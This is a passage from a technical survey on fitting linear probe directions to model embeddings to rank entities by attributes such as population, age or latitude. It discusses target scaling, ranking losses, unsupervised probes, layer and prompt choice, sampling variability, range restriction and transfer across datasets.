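| 100,000 | −0.24 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 10 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With raw populations, the sum is practically the largest town minus the average of the other four. It will contain whatever is peculiar to that town, and it hardly distinguishes a village from a city of 100,000. Logarithms space the towns by ratio, so each tenfold increase counts the same. Ranks space them evenly, but then the regression targets for the two smallest towns are as far apart as those for the two largest, even though the two smallest differ by only a hundred people. Ranks also depend on which other towns are in the collection.

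Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, predicted statistics about counties, districts and companies from hidden states. They took logarithms of skewed variables that are never negative. For skewed variables with negative values, which have no logarithm, they took cube roots, so that −8 becomes −2 and 1,000 becomes 10. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fitted probes to the base-2 logarithms of numbers in a text. A fixed error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a fixed percentage of the number. Their best probe for one model had a median error of 2.3% on artificial prompts.

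None of these transformations changes the true order, so a researcher who only wants a ranking can fit a direction to each of several targets and keep the direction with the highest Spearman correlation on validation entities.

### When the wrong scale still gives the right direction

Under some conditions the choice of scale matters much less. Suppose the true relation is

y = g(**β** · **x**) + noise,

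where **β** is the direction we want and g is an unknown increasing function, such as the exponential that turns log population into population. Brillinger showed around 1980 that ordinary least squares of y on **x** finds the direction of **β** anyway, given enough data, if the embeddings follow a normal distribution. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended this to other distributions and to any fitting method that minimises a convex loss.

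With many entities, the least-squares weights approach Σ⁻¹Cov(**x**, y), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Let s = **β** · **x** be an entity's true score. Since y depends on **x** only through s, we can replace **x** in that covariance by its average among entities with the same s. Assume that this average moves along a straight line as s increases. The line then runs in the direction Σ**β**, so Cov(**x**, y) is Σ**β** multiplied by Cov(s, g(s))/Var(s). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shows that the weights approach **β** times this number. *The Lagrange approach in the monotone single index model* (2018) points out that the number is positive when g is increasing, so the axis isn't reversed.

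The straight-line assumption holds for every direction if the embeddings have an *elliptical* distribution, such as a normal distribution, in which the surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids. With enough towns, fitting raw populations would then give the same rank axis as fitting their logarithms, but the few enormous values would make the estimate noisier for any given number of towns.

The result fails when the average embedding follows a curve. For example, five towns might have embeddings (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) and populations of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million. The first coordinate ranks them correctly, but the points lie on a parabola. Least squares on the logarithms of the populations gives exactly the first axis. On raw populations it gives the direction (0.84, 0.54), because the second coordinate helps to predict the very large population of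 the last town. The scores are then 0.47, −0.30, 0, 1.38 and 3.84, which rank the smallest town above the next two.

Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, calculated how large the error can be. If θ is the angle between the fitted direction and the true one (in coordinates scaled by the covariance matrix), then

sin²θ ≤ ν(1 − R²) / (R²(1 − ν)),

where ν measures how strongly the average embedding curves and R² is that of the regression. Little curvature or a good fit therefore guarantees a small error. In their example, the points fill a square evenly and the true direction is (1, 1/3). With an R² of 0.5, the fitted direction can be up to 16.4 degrees off. If g is known to be increasing, the error is never more than 12.5 degrees, even when R² is very low.

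Hall and Li (1993), in *On almost Linearity of Low Dimensional Projections from High Dimensional Data*, proved that the straight-line assumption nearly holds for most directions when there are many coordinates. But entities often form clusters by country, century or type, and if the attribute being studied differs between clusters, its direction may well be one of the exceptions.

The penalty in ridge regression also tilts the weights towards coordinates with high variance. *Inference In High-dimensional Single-Index Models Under Symmetric Designs* (2019) uses the same theory to motivate penalised regression, but the theorem covers unpenalised regression with unlimited data, so it is only a loose guide to a probe with 5,000 coordinates and 1,000 entities. When the attribute is population, taking logarithms before fitting the probe is safer.

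### Learning from comparisons

A researcher can avoid choosing a scale for the attribute by fitting the direction **w** to comparisons between entities. If entity i should rank above entity j, then **w** · (**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ) should be positive, where **x**ᵢ and **x**ⱼ are their embeddings. Each pair is one training example, with the difference between the two embeddings as its input.

The *ranking support vector machine* minimises

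½‖**w**‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − **w** · (**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all pairs in which i should rank above j. A pair adds nothing to the sum if its scores are in the right order with a gap of at least 1. The constant C sets how much violations count against the length of **w**. If a perfect ranking is possible and C is large, the method finds the direction that makes the smallest gap between neighbours as large as possible. For the five animals this is exactly (1, 0), where the scores are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7.

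*Entity Embeddings with Conceptual Subspaces as a Basis for Plausible Reasoning* (Jameel and Schockaert, 2016) fits directions to embeddings of people, places and other entities learned from Wikipedia. It combines 26 numerical attributes from Wikidata, such as date of birth and boiling point, with types of entity to get 73 ranking problems with at least 30 entities each. For each problem, it fits a direction to 60% of the entities, tunes the settings on 20% and measures the Spearman correlation on the remaining 20%.

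The logistic version replaces each pair's term with

−log σ(**w** · (**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard model of contests, can be used with each entity's projection as its strength. It treats σ(**w** · (**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ)) as the probability that i beats j, so two entities with equal projections have an even chance. It suits human judgements, which sometimes contradict each other. Like the support vector machine, it needs a penalty on **w**, because if some direction ranks all the training pairs correctly, lengthening **w** in that direction always lowers the loss.

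Both methods train the probe to put pairs in the right order, which is what a rank correlation measures. Least squares also counts it as an error when an elephant's score is too high, even though that puts no pair in the wrong order. The places in Gurnee and Tegmark's collection form nearly 800 million pairs, so a researcher would have to work with a sample. The researcher should also split the data by entity and not by pair, because if Paris appears in both training and test pairs, the probe may have memorised Paris.

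Yuchi and colleagues also use a logistic classifier for comparisons, but they give a language model both numbers in one prompt. They ask a question such as which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580, and classify the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Because that state comes after both numbers, the classifier tests whether the model has already compared them. The methods above embed each entity separately and then compare the entities by their projections.

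### Directions without labels

The simplest method without labels is to use the first principal component as the rank axis. For the five animals it is about (0.94, 0.35), which ranks them correctly because size accounts for most of the variation in this tiny set. If we multiply the second coordinate by ten, the first principal component points mostly along it and ranks the cat below the mouse and the horse below the dog. Least squares would still give the right order, because it can shrink the weight on that coordinate. The principal component method therefore depends on the attribute varying more than anything else among the chosen entities, and in Gurnee and Tegmark's data the type of entity varied more than the attribute did.

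In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) adapt a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that looks for a direction separating true statements from false ones. That method uses only the fact that a statement and its negation must get opposite answers. To rank items, Stoehr and colleagues put each one into a prompt that names the attribute, such as "The size of China is" followed by a blank, and take the model's vector for the blank. A linear probe turns each vector into a score between 0 and 1, s = σ(**w** · **x** + b). They train the probe with one of several losses, none of which uses the true order.

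The margin loss for two items A and B is

min( max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m) ).

The pairwise margin loss simplifies to max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|), so it is zero if the two scores are at least m apart, whichever is higher. The triplet loss applies the same rule to distances, so for any three items, the scores of two of them should be at clearly different distances from the score of the third. A third loss, based on ordinal regression, uses the whole list. The probe gets one threshold per rank, and the loss is lower when all N items pass the first threshold, N − 1 pass the second, and so on, with each item clearly passing or failing each threshold.

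These losses spread the items out but contain no information about which order is right. With only a few items and several hundred dimensions, a probe can put the items in any order and still bring the margin loss to zero if m is small enough. If the probe finds the right order more often than chance, this must be because the prompt makes the attribute prominent in the vectors and training tends to settle on prominent directions. In their tests on two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, the probes ranked items better than the models did when prompted directly, and the triplet loss did best on average. The gap between probing and prompting was narrower with a model of 7 billion parameters.

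The losses also don't determine the sign of the direction, so Stoehr and colleagues treat an order and its reverse as equivalent and score whichever fits better. This raises the chance baseline. A random order of four items gets 69% of the pairs right on average, instead of 50%, if it is reversed whenever that improves the score. In practice, one labelled pair would be enough to determine the sign.

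Critics of the original method argue that it may pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the data. Stoehr and colleagues reply that their main aim is to predict rankings well. They also test probes on ranking tasks not used in training, where the unsupervised probes perform nearly as well as supervised ones. This answers the objection if the goal is to produce a ranking, but anyone who wants to know what a direction represents still has to check it against labels.

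### Layer, token and prompt

With a language model, the researcher has to choose a hidden state before fitting anything. Researchers usually choose the layer empirically. Yuchi and colleagues fit a probe at every layer, pick the one with the highest R² on validation data, and report its score on separate test data. Buckmann and colleagues use the 25th of 32 layers because it did best on average, although the differences were small except at layer 5, the earliest they tried. Heinzerling and Inui use a point 30% of the way through the model. They edited hidden states at different places and chose the one where the edits had the most regular effect on the birth years in the model's answers, which may not be where a probe reads the attribute best.

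The *token* determines how much text the hidden state can reflect. At the last token of a name, the model has processed nothing after the name. At the last token of a sentence such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", which Buckmann and colleagues use, the model has also processed the question and is about to produce the number. Averaging over all the tokens of a name is natural for static word vectors, but here it would include states computed before the model had processed the whole name. For news headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark got better results from a full stop added after the headline than from its last word.

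The *prompt* affects what a successful probe shows. If a probe can read a county's unemployment rate from the bare name, the model computes something related to unemployment whenever it processes that name. If the probe works only after a sentence that mentions unemployment, the model may retrieve the information only when prompted for it. Using a bare name also takes less compute, since one embedding serves for every attribute. Buckmann and colleagues generally got better results with the full sentence, while Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for the fact made little difference.

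Directions can also be specific to the format of the input. Yuchi and colleagues fitted one probe to ordinary decimal numbers and another to numbers in scientific notation. Each worked well on its own format, but R² fell to 0.56 when they applied the decimal probe to scientific notation, and to 0.34 the other way round. A probe fitted to both formats together had an R² above 0.998 on each, so a shared direction exists, but fitting a probe to one format alone didn't find it.

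### The true value or the model's own answer

The last decision is which labels to fit the probe to. Gurnee and Tegmark used true coordinates and dates, so a good score shows that the embeddings contain accurate information about the world. Heinzerling and Inui used the model's own answers, whether or not they were correct, so a good score shows that the embeddings contain information about what the model will output. A model that consistently gave wrong birth years could score just as well.

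For facts that the model usually gets right, the correct answer and the model's answer are nearly the same target, so a probe can't distinguish them. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) fits one probe to the correct answer and another to the option that the model chooses. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate. The probe for the correct answer was less accurate, but was still right more often than the model. The hidden states thus held information about both answers in cases where they differed.

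Yuchi and colleagues found a much wider gap. On comparisons between ordinary and scientific notation, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, while classifiers on their hidden states were 93.5% to 98.9% accurate. Two of the models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always named the second number, so a probe fitted to their answers would have had almost no variation to predict. The comparison favoured the classifiers, though, because they were trained on labelled pairs, while the models answered after seeing one example. Fine-tuning on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Much of the original gap therefore came from the models' lack of training in giving the answer.

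A model's answers can also make poor labels. Buckmann and colleagues had to discard some impossible ones, such as unemployment rates above 50%. For most of the county statistics they plotted, the answers bunched at a few values, so many counties tied and there was little order to fit. Population was the exception. For common statistics like population, the model's answers were at least as good as the probe's estimates. For rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the probe fitted to true values was much more accurate. A researcher therefore needs the true figures to claim that an embedding ranks counties by overdue mortgages, though the model's answers are the right target for a claim about how the model will answer.

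## How the result depends on which entities are sampled

Every rank correlation for an axis depends on two samples of entities, one used to fit the axis and one used to score it. A poor fitting sample gives a poor axis, while the choice of scoring sample can make the same axis look much better or worse.

### Fitting an axis to a few images, or to two

Sonthalia and colleagues refitted their axes on smaller and smaller subsets of three large image collections. Adience has over 11,000 faces for fitting, and about 1,000 were enough to close 95% of the gap between an untrained encoder and regression on the full data. The average Spearman correlation across their seven encoders was 0.266 for untrained encoders and 0.861 with the full data, so closing 95% of the gap corresponds to about 0.83. On AVA, a collection of photographs that people rated for beauty, the axis needed about 8,000 or 16,000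 of the 230,000 images, depending on the encoder.

The choice of images matters more when there are very few of them. An axis drawn through two Adience faces from opposite ends of the age scale scored about 0.75 on average, while regression on a similarly small number of randomly chosen, age-labeled faces scored close to 0. Axes from extreme images did at least as well as regression up to about 1,000 images, after which regression did better.

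Sonthalia and colleagues picked their extreme images from a labelled training set. A web search would return some wrong images, so 0.75 may be optimistic for a user without labels.

### A noise model

A simple model shows why distant pairs work so well. Suppose every embedding is

**x** = a**w** + **e**,

where a is the entity's value on the attribute, **w** is the true direction (a unit vector) and **e** is random noise, independent in each of the d coordinates with standard deviation s. If two entities differ by D on the attribute, the difference between their embeddings is D**w** plus noise with variance 2s² in each coordinate. The squared length of that noise is about 2ds², and nearly all of it lies at right angles to **w**. By Pythagoras, the cosine between the fitted axis and **w** is about

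D / √(D² + 2ds²).

Suppose each embedding has 500 coordinates with noise of 0.1 in each, and the attribute has a standard deviation of 1. Two random entities differ in the attribute by about 1 on average. At that difference, the cosine between the attribute's direction and the difference of the two embeddings is 0.30, an angle of 72 degrees. If one entity is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the other is 2.5 below, they differ by 5 and the cosine rises to 0.85.

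An axis 72 degrees off sounds useless, but in this model it ranks new entities very well. If c is its cosine with **w**, a new entity's projection is ca plus noise with standard deviation s, so the projection's correlation with the attribute is

cσ / √(c²σ² + s²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the attribute. With c = 0.30 this is 0.95. The noise that spoiled the axis was long because it added up over 500 coordinates, whereas a new entity's noise matters only along the one line onto which we project it.

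Averaging k entities at each end divides the noise term 2ds² by k. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that variance similarly falls roughly as 1/N for directions that separate examples of a concept, such as stripes, from N random examples. They confirmed this on images, text, tables and image–text models by fitting 50 directions at each of several values of N between 10 and 300. On tabular data, the difference of means gave the most stable direction for a given amount of computing. But they kept the concept examples fixed, so their variance doesn't include the effect of choosing different concept examples.

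In the model, sampling entities from the two ends also takes fewer labels. Ten labeled entities, five at each end with the ends 5 apart, give a cosine of 0.96. Weighting each embedding by its label and adding them up would take about 60 randomly chosen entities to reach the same cosine.

### When other attributes are the noise

The model predicts that even a random pair should score about 0.95 at ranking new faces, but Sonthalia and colleagues got nearly 0 from a few random faces. Their fitting procedure may explain part of the gap. In their main experiments, they ran the regression for 100 passes through the data in batches of 128. If they kept those settings, each pass through a handful of images was a single step, so the fit took only 100 steps.

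The larger problem is probably the assumption that noise is equal in all directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the hidden states it studied have 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimensionality below 100, because most of the variance lies along a few directions. Photographs of faces also differ in pose, lighting and background, any of which may vary more in the embedding than age does.

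We can add one such attribute to the model, with its own direction at right angles to **w** and a standard deviation of 3. Suppose the two entities in each pair also differ by 3 on this attribute, slightly less than the average for a random pair. For two groups of 50, the averages typically differ by 0.6.

| Fitted to | Cosine with **w**, noise only | Correlation on new entities | Cosine with a second attribute | Correlation on new entities |
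|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, 1 apart | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| One pair, 5 apart | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 50 at each end, 5 apart | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For the pair that is 1 apart, the second attribute lowers the cosine only from 0.30 to 0.22, but the correlation falls sharply. New entities vary a lot along the second attribute's direction, so a small tilt towards it lowers the correlation far more than a large tilt spread over hundreds of coordinates along which they vary little.

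Averaging works here because the second attribute is unrelated to the first. It wouldn't remove an attribute that correlates with age, like the black-and-white photos in the earlier example. Regression can correct for such an attribute once it has enough labelled entities, which may be why it eventually outperforms the extreme pairs.

### How far chance moves a score

The simplest scoring problem is having too few entities. For an axis unrelated to the attribute, Spearman correlation on n independent entities has variance 1/(n − 1), and Kendall's tau has variance 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)) (*Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, 2026). The table gives the standard deviations, together with an approximate 95% interval for an axis that scores 0.8.

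| Held-out entities | Chance spread, Spearman | Chance spread, Kendall | Interval around a Spearman of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.32 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

With ten entities, an axis unrelated to the attribute scores 0.56 or more about one time in twenty, so the best of 33 layers could easily reach that score by chance.

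The intervals are lopsided because a correlation can't exceed 1. We compute them with the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). The standard deviation of z is about √(1.06/(n − 3)), so we add and subtract 1.96 standard deviations from z and convert the results back to correlations. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) reports simulations in which intervals computed without the transformation were sometimes slightly inaccurate for small samples with correlations of 0.8, and the transformation improved them.

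All of this assumes that the entities are independent. *Nonsense rank correlations* studies an extreme violation of this assumption, two unrelated random walks. A standard test's significance threshold shrinks as the walks get longer, but the correlations between them don't, so the test finds significant correlations too often. Shuffling the values of one walk doesn't help, because it destroys the dependence between neighbouring values that caused the problem.

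Entities in a ranking test often come in clusters, which causes a milder form of the same problem. If 1,000 towns lie in 20 countries, and both the attribute and the projection depend mainly on the country, the spread of correlations expected by chance is closer to 0.23, the value for 20 independent entities, than to 0.03, the value for 1,000.

The 4,531 test images in Sonthalia and colleagues' head-pose data are frames from only 6 videos. The seven untrained encoders scored from −0.13 to 0.55 on sideways tilt. If the images were independent, chance scores would have a standard deviation of 0.015, putting −0.13 almost nine standard deviations below zero. More likely, the result depends heavily on which six videos were in the test set.

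### The range of the scoring sample

Ranking a mouse, a dog and an elephant by size is easier than ranking three breeds of terrier. Psychologists call the resulting drop in correlation *range restriction*. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, describe the usual case, in which a university wants to know how well an entrance exam predicts success but has results only for the applicants it admitted. They give a formula by Thorndike that recovers the correlation among all applicants. Turned around, it predicts the correlation r in a narrow sample from the correlation R in the full population:

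r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²),

where u is the sample's standard deviation on the attribute divided by the population's.

Suppose the correlation R is 0.9 in the full population. The attribute then accounts for 81% of the variance in the projections, and the other 19% is error. If the attribute's standard deviation in the sample is only 30% of its value in the population, the attribute's part shrinks to 0.3² × 81, or about 7.3, while the error stays at 19. The correlation falls to the square root of 7.3/26.3, or about 0.53, even though the axis is the same.

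Conversely, a wider spread of entities raises the correlation. An axis with a correlation of 0.5 would reach 0.76 in a sample with twice the spread, such as one made up mostly of very young and very old faces. Extreme entities are therefore good for fitting an axis but bad for scoring it, unless the axis will be used to separate extremes.

Thorndike's formula assumes a straight-line relation and errors of the same size at all values. It applies to Pearson correlation, so it is only a guide for Spearman, but it is still useful for checking comparisons. Sonthalia and colleagues' axes scored 0.861 on average on Adience, whose age groups run from infancy to over 60, and 0.766 on UTKFace, where they used only ages 21 to 60. A spread about 30% smaller would be enough to produce the whole difference. The collections also differ in other ways, so range may not be the cause. Among their crowd collections,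 the one with the narrowest range (9 to 578 people) had the highest average score.

### Samples of famous entities

Researchers usually leave out obscure entities, since a language model may have learned nothing about them. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. Heinzerling and Inui sampled only from the top tenth of entities, ranked by the length of their Wikipedia article and their number of links in Wikidata. Both results are therefore about well-known entities, and there is some evidence that the results wouldn't hold for obscure ones.

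*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) provides the most direct evidence. It compares the errors of coordinate probes with how often each country's name appears in a sample of the model's training text. Errors were smaller for places in countries that were named more often. Error had no such correlation with a country's population, although populous countries tend to be mentioned more.

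In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts such as which city is a country's capital. For each of 25 relations, they approximated the model's computation with a linear map from the subject's hidden state to the answer's. They tested whether editing the subject's state with this map changed the model's answer as intended. The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and answer occurred together in training. It was consistently high once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,000 times for a 6-billion-parameter model, and 4,000 times for a 1-billion-parameter model. These are relations between names, not orderings, and three models are too few to establish a threshold. But if population or birth year behaves similarly,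 testing a probe on famous towns and people will overstate how well the model orders obscure ones.

Filtering by fame can also lower a score, because famous towns tend to be large and the filter narrows the range of populations. Pfaffel and colleagues call this *indirect* restriction, because the selection uses a different variable from the one being studied.

The filter can create a false cue. A small town passes it only if the town is known for something, such as a battle or a beach. Words about tourism are therefore associated with small populations in the filtered sample, and a probe can use them to rank towns by size, though this would fail on ordinary villages.

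It is hard to tell whether Gurnee and Tegmark's weakest results come from the obscurity of the entities or the small area they cover. For their largest model, R² was 0.911 for places around the world and 0.359 for places in New York City. They had expected the lower score because most of the New York entities are obscure. But the city also spans less than half a degree of latitude, so an error that hardly matters on a world map would scramble the order of places there. Testing equally obscure places spread across a continent would help distinguish the two explanations.

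### Order between groups and within them

When entities fall into groups, one correlation can hide two very different results. Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, split the total into a correlation between the groups' medians, ρ_b, and a correlation of ranks within groups, ρ_w. For large groups,

ρ_total ≈ ρ_b √(I_A I_P) + ρ_w √((1 − I_A)(1 − I_P)).

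Here I_A is the *intraclass correlation* of the attribute, which measures how similar the ranks of two random members of the same group are, and I_P is the same measure for the projections. When both are high, we can learn almost nothing from the total about order within groups.

For example, suppose I_A is 0.9 for the latitudes of towns grouped by country. An axis that places every town at its country's average latitude would have a total correlation of about 0.95, even though it doesn't order the towns within a country. An axis that tracks latitude both between and within countries, with some error, might have a total correlation of only 0.90.

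The within-country scores distinguish the two axes, but range restriction also applies to them. Towns in one country would have about 32% of the world's spread in latitude, so by Thorndike's formula the second axis should score about 0.55 within countries. A researcher who compared its within-country score with 0.90 instead of 0.55 would wrongly conclude that the axis had failed.

### From one collection to another

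In the tests described so far, the entities used for fitting and scoring come from the same collection and share its quirks. Sonthalia and colleagues also fitted axes on one collection and scored them on another.

| Fitted on | Scored on | Spearman | Score of the target's own axis | Cosine of the two axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adience (age) | UTKFace (age) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| UTKFace (age) | Adience (age) | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
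| UCF-QNRF (crowd size) | ShanghaiTech-A (crowd size) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| ShanghaiTech-B (crowd size) | ShanghaiTech-A (crowd size) | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| AVA (beauty) | KonIQ-10k (image quality) | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| AVA (beauty) | ShanghaiTech-B (crowd size) | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| UTKFace (age) | KonIQ-10k (image quality) | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

The age axes transfer fairly well, though better from Adience to UTKFace than the other way. Sonthalia and colleagues attribute this to differences in quality between the collections. Age range may matter too, because a sample of people aged 21 to 60 includes no children on whom to fit the axis. Transfer between the crowd collections is also uneven. ShanghaiTech-B consists of street scenes with small crowds, and its axis does poorly on the much larger crowds of ShanghaiTech-A. The UCF-QNRF axis, fitted on 1,201 images, ranks ShanghaiTech-A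 better than that collection's own axis, which was fitted on only 300.

The strangest result is that the beauty axis ranks street scenes by number of people (0.49) slightly better than it ranks KonIQ-10k's photographs by quality (0.45). With 316 test images, the chance spread is 0.06, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the 0.49. Perhaps the busier streets in this collection also differ in light or composition.

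Sonthalia and colleagues report 32 transfers between unrelated attributes. Ignoring the sign, the median correlation is 0.11, but three exceed 0.3, including −0.39 when a crowd axis is used to rank Adience faces by age. A transfer score should therefore be compared with the scores of unrelated axes on the same target. All ten transfers between collections with the same attribute score higher than every unrelated axis on their target. The weakest, from KonIQ-10k to AVA, scores 0.28, more than twice the best unrelated axis there (0.13). The UTKFace axis scores 0.55 on Adience, which is only about 1.4 times the crowd axis's score, ignoring the sign.

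### Similar rankings from different directions

Sonthalia and colleagues treat the cosine of 0.36 between the two age axes as a sign of a shared age direction. This cosine is high for a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions typically have cosines of 0.02 to 0.04. But cosine predicts transfer badly for some pairs in the table. The UTKFace and KonIQ-10k axes have a cosine of 0.22 and almost no transfer, while the beauty and crowd axes have a cosine of 0.08 and substantial transfer.

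Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend a cosine that takes the data into account. For two directions **u** and **v**, and the covariance matrix Σ of the target embeddings, it is

**u**ᵀΣ**v** / √(**u**ᵀΣ**u** · **v**ᵀΣ**v**).

This is simply the correlation between the target entities' projections onto the two directions. Directions in which the entities hardly vary hardly count.

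Ying and colleagues tested the weighted cosine on yes-or-no probes from three language models. They fitted a probe on one dataset, measured its pairwise accuracy on another, and compared that accuracy with the probe's cosine to a probe fitted on the second dataset. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variance in accuracy in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The weighted cosine worked less well for directions computed from differences of means, where it explained 79%, and nobody has shown that it predicts Spearman correlation equally well.

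In the noise model, too, refitting can change the direction a lot while barely changing the ranking. Two axes fitted to separate random pairs, each with a cosine of 0.30 to the true direction, have a cosine of only about 0.09 with each other, but their projections of new entities correlate at 0.91.

Real models behave this way too. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), Said, Oguntade and colleagues looked for a direction separating pleased messages from annoyed ones in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They repeatedly split their topics into halves and computed a direction from each half. At the last token, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, depending on the model, but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Probes could still predict the sentiment of Yoruba messages better than chance, with 62.5% accuracy in the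 model whose cosine was 0.10.

A direction can be stable across samples and still track the wrong attribute. In one model, Said and colleagues found a layer where the directions from the two halves agreed almost perfectly for Yoruba (0.94), but the direction was nearly identical to one for sentence length. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) refitted its probes for chemical properties on 100 resamples of the training data and got cosines close to 1 for nearly all of them, but it also warns that a stable direction can reflect a confound.

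Cosines from different kinds of resampling aren't comparable. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.74 to 0.80 in early layers and above 0.80 in later ones, over 200 bootstrap resamples. A *bootstrap* resample draws as many entities as the original sample, with replacement, so it contains about 63% of the original entities. Because of this overlap, the cosine between its direction and the full sample's direction is higher than the cosine between directions from two halves with no entities in common.

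### A resampling protocol

For a new ordering, a researcher can check most of this without running the network again, because the embeddings are already stored.

1. **Describe the population.** Report the attribute's standard deviation in the fitting and scoring samples, and any cutoff for fame. Two scores are comparable only if the spreads are similar or the researcher has corrected for the difference.

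2. **Divide the entities by group.** Keep all frames of a video, or all versions of a name, on the same side. Said and colleagues keep whole topics together and use separate topics to choose the layer.

3. **Refit on random subsets.** Draw perhaps 100 subsets at each of several sizes, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 entities, fit an axis to each, and score them all on the same held-out entities. The spread of the scores measures the effect of the fitting sample. If the median is still rising at the largest size, more entities would give a better axis.

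4. **Resample the scoring entities.** Keep one axis fixed, draw the held-out groups with replacement 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Drawing whole countries instead of single towns allows for the similarity of towns within a country. With only a handful of groups, even this interval is rough.

5. **Compare the axes.** For axes fitted to subsets with no entities in common, report both their cosine and the correlation between their projections of held-out entities. Claims about the ranking need only a high correlation between projections. Claims about one particular direction, for instance in order to edit hidden states along it, need a high cosine as well.

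6. **Score between and within groups.** Report the correlation of group medians and the correlation within groups, and compare the second with what Thorndike's formula predicts for the narrower range. Leaving whole groups out of the fitting is a stricter test.

7. **Try another collection.** Score the axis on entities that someone else gathered, next to several axes for unrelated attributes.

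## Orderings in word vectors

Word vectors are the simplest place to look for orderings, because we know roughly what information goes into them. GloVe counts how often each word i occurs near each other word j. It then gives every word a main vector **w**, a context vector **c** and a constant b, and fits them so that, in the form Jameel and Schockaert use,

**w**ᵢ · **c**ⱼ + bᵢ + bⱼ ≈ log(number of times i occurs near j).

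If we write this equation once for "large" and once for "small" and subtract, bᵢ cancels:

**w**ᵢ · (**c**_large − **c**_small) ≈ log(times near "large" / times near "small") + a constant.

The direction on the left therefore ranks animals by how much more often they occur near "large" than near "small". The formula describes semantic projection only roughly, because semantic projection uses the main vectors of "large" and "small" instead of their context vectors. Also, 300 coordinates can't reproduce every count exactly, so an animal's score partly depends on which words occur near similar words.

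### Semantic projection against human ratings

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested the method on nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. Most have 50 members. The researchers paired these categories with 17 features, such as size, danger and cost, and used their own judgement and a survey to choose 56 of the 153 possible pairs. For each pair, 25 people rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. The ends of the slider were labelled with the same opposite words that define the scale in the vector space. Raters hardly agreed on four pairs, including clothing by size, so Grand and colleagues dropped these and analysed the remaining 52.

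The median Pearson correlation between projections and average ratings was 0.47, and 25 pairs exceeded 0.5. The median pairwise accuracy was 65%. On both measures, 32 of the 52 pairs did significantly better than shuffled labels. The results varied widely by feature, as this selection shows.

| Feature | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
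| Danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| Age | names 0.62, clothing 0.56, professions 0.24 |
| Intelligence | names 0.65, cities 0.18, animals 0.08 |
| Cost | states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |

Some of these attributes have no true value. A first name has no level of intelligence, for example, so the 0.65 for names means that the vectors encode a stereotype that the raters hold. Ordering cities by latitude is different because the correct order doesn't depend on what people think.

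Disagreement among raters explains few of the failures. When Grand and colleagues split the raters into two halves, the halves' average ratings had a median correlation of 0.94. Dividing the results by this ceiling raises their median only from 0.47 to 0.52. Their preprint used a lower ceiling of 0.76, the typical correlation between one rater and the average of the others, and reported an adjusted median of 0.61. The 0.94 ceiling is fairer because the projections are compared with an average over about 25 people, which is much less noisy than one person's ratings. The preprint also put pairwise accuracy at 90% of its ceiling, but that ceiling was 73%, and a random order would reach 68% of it.

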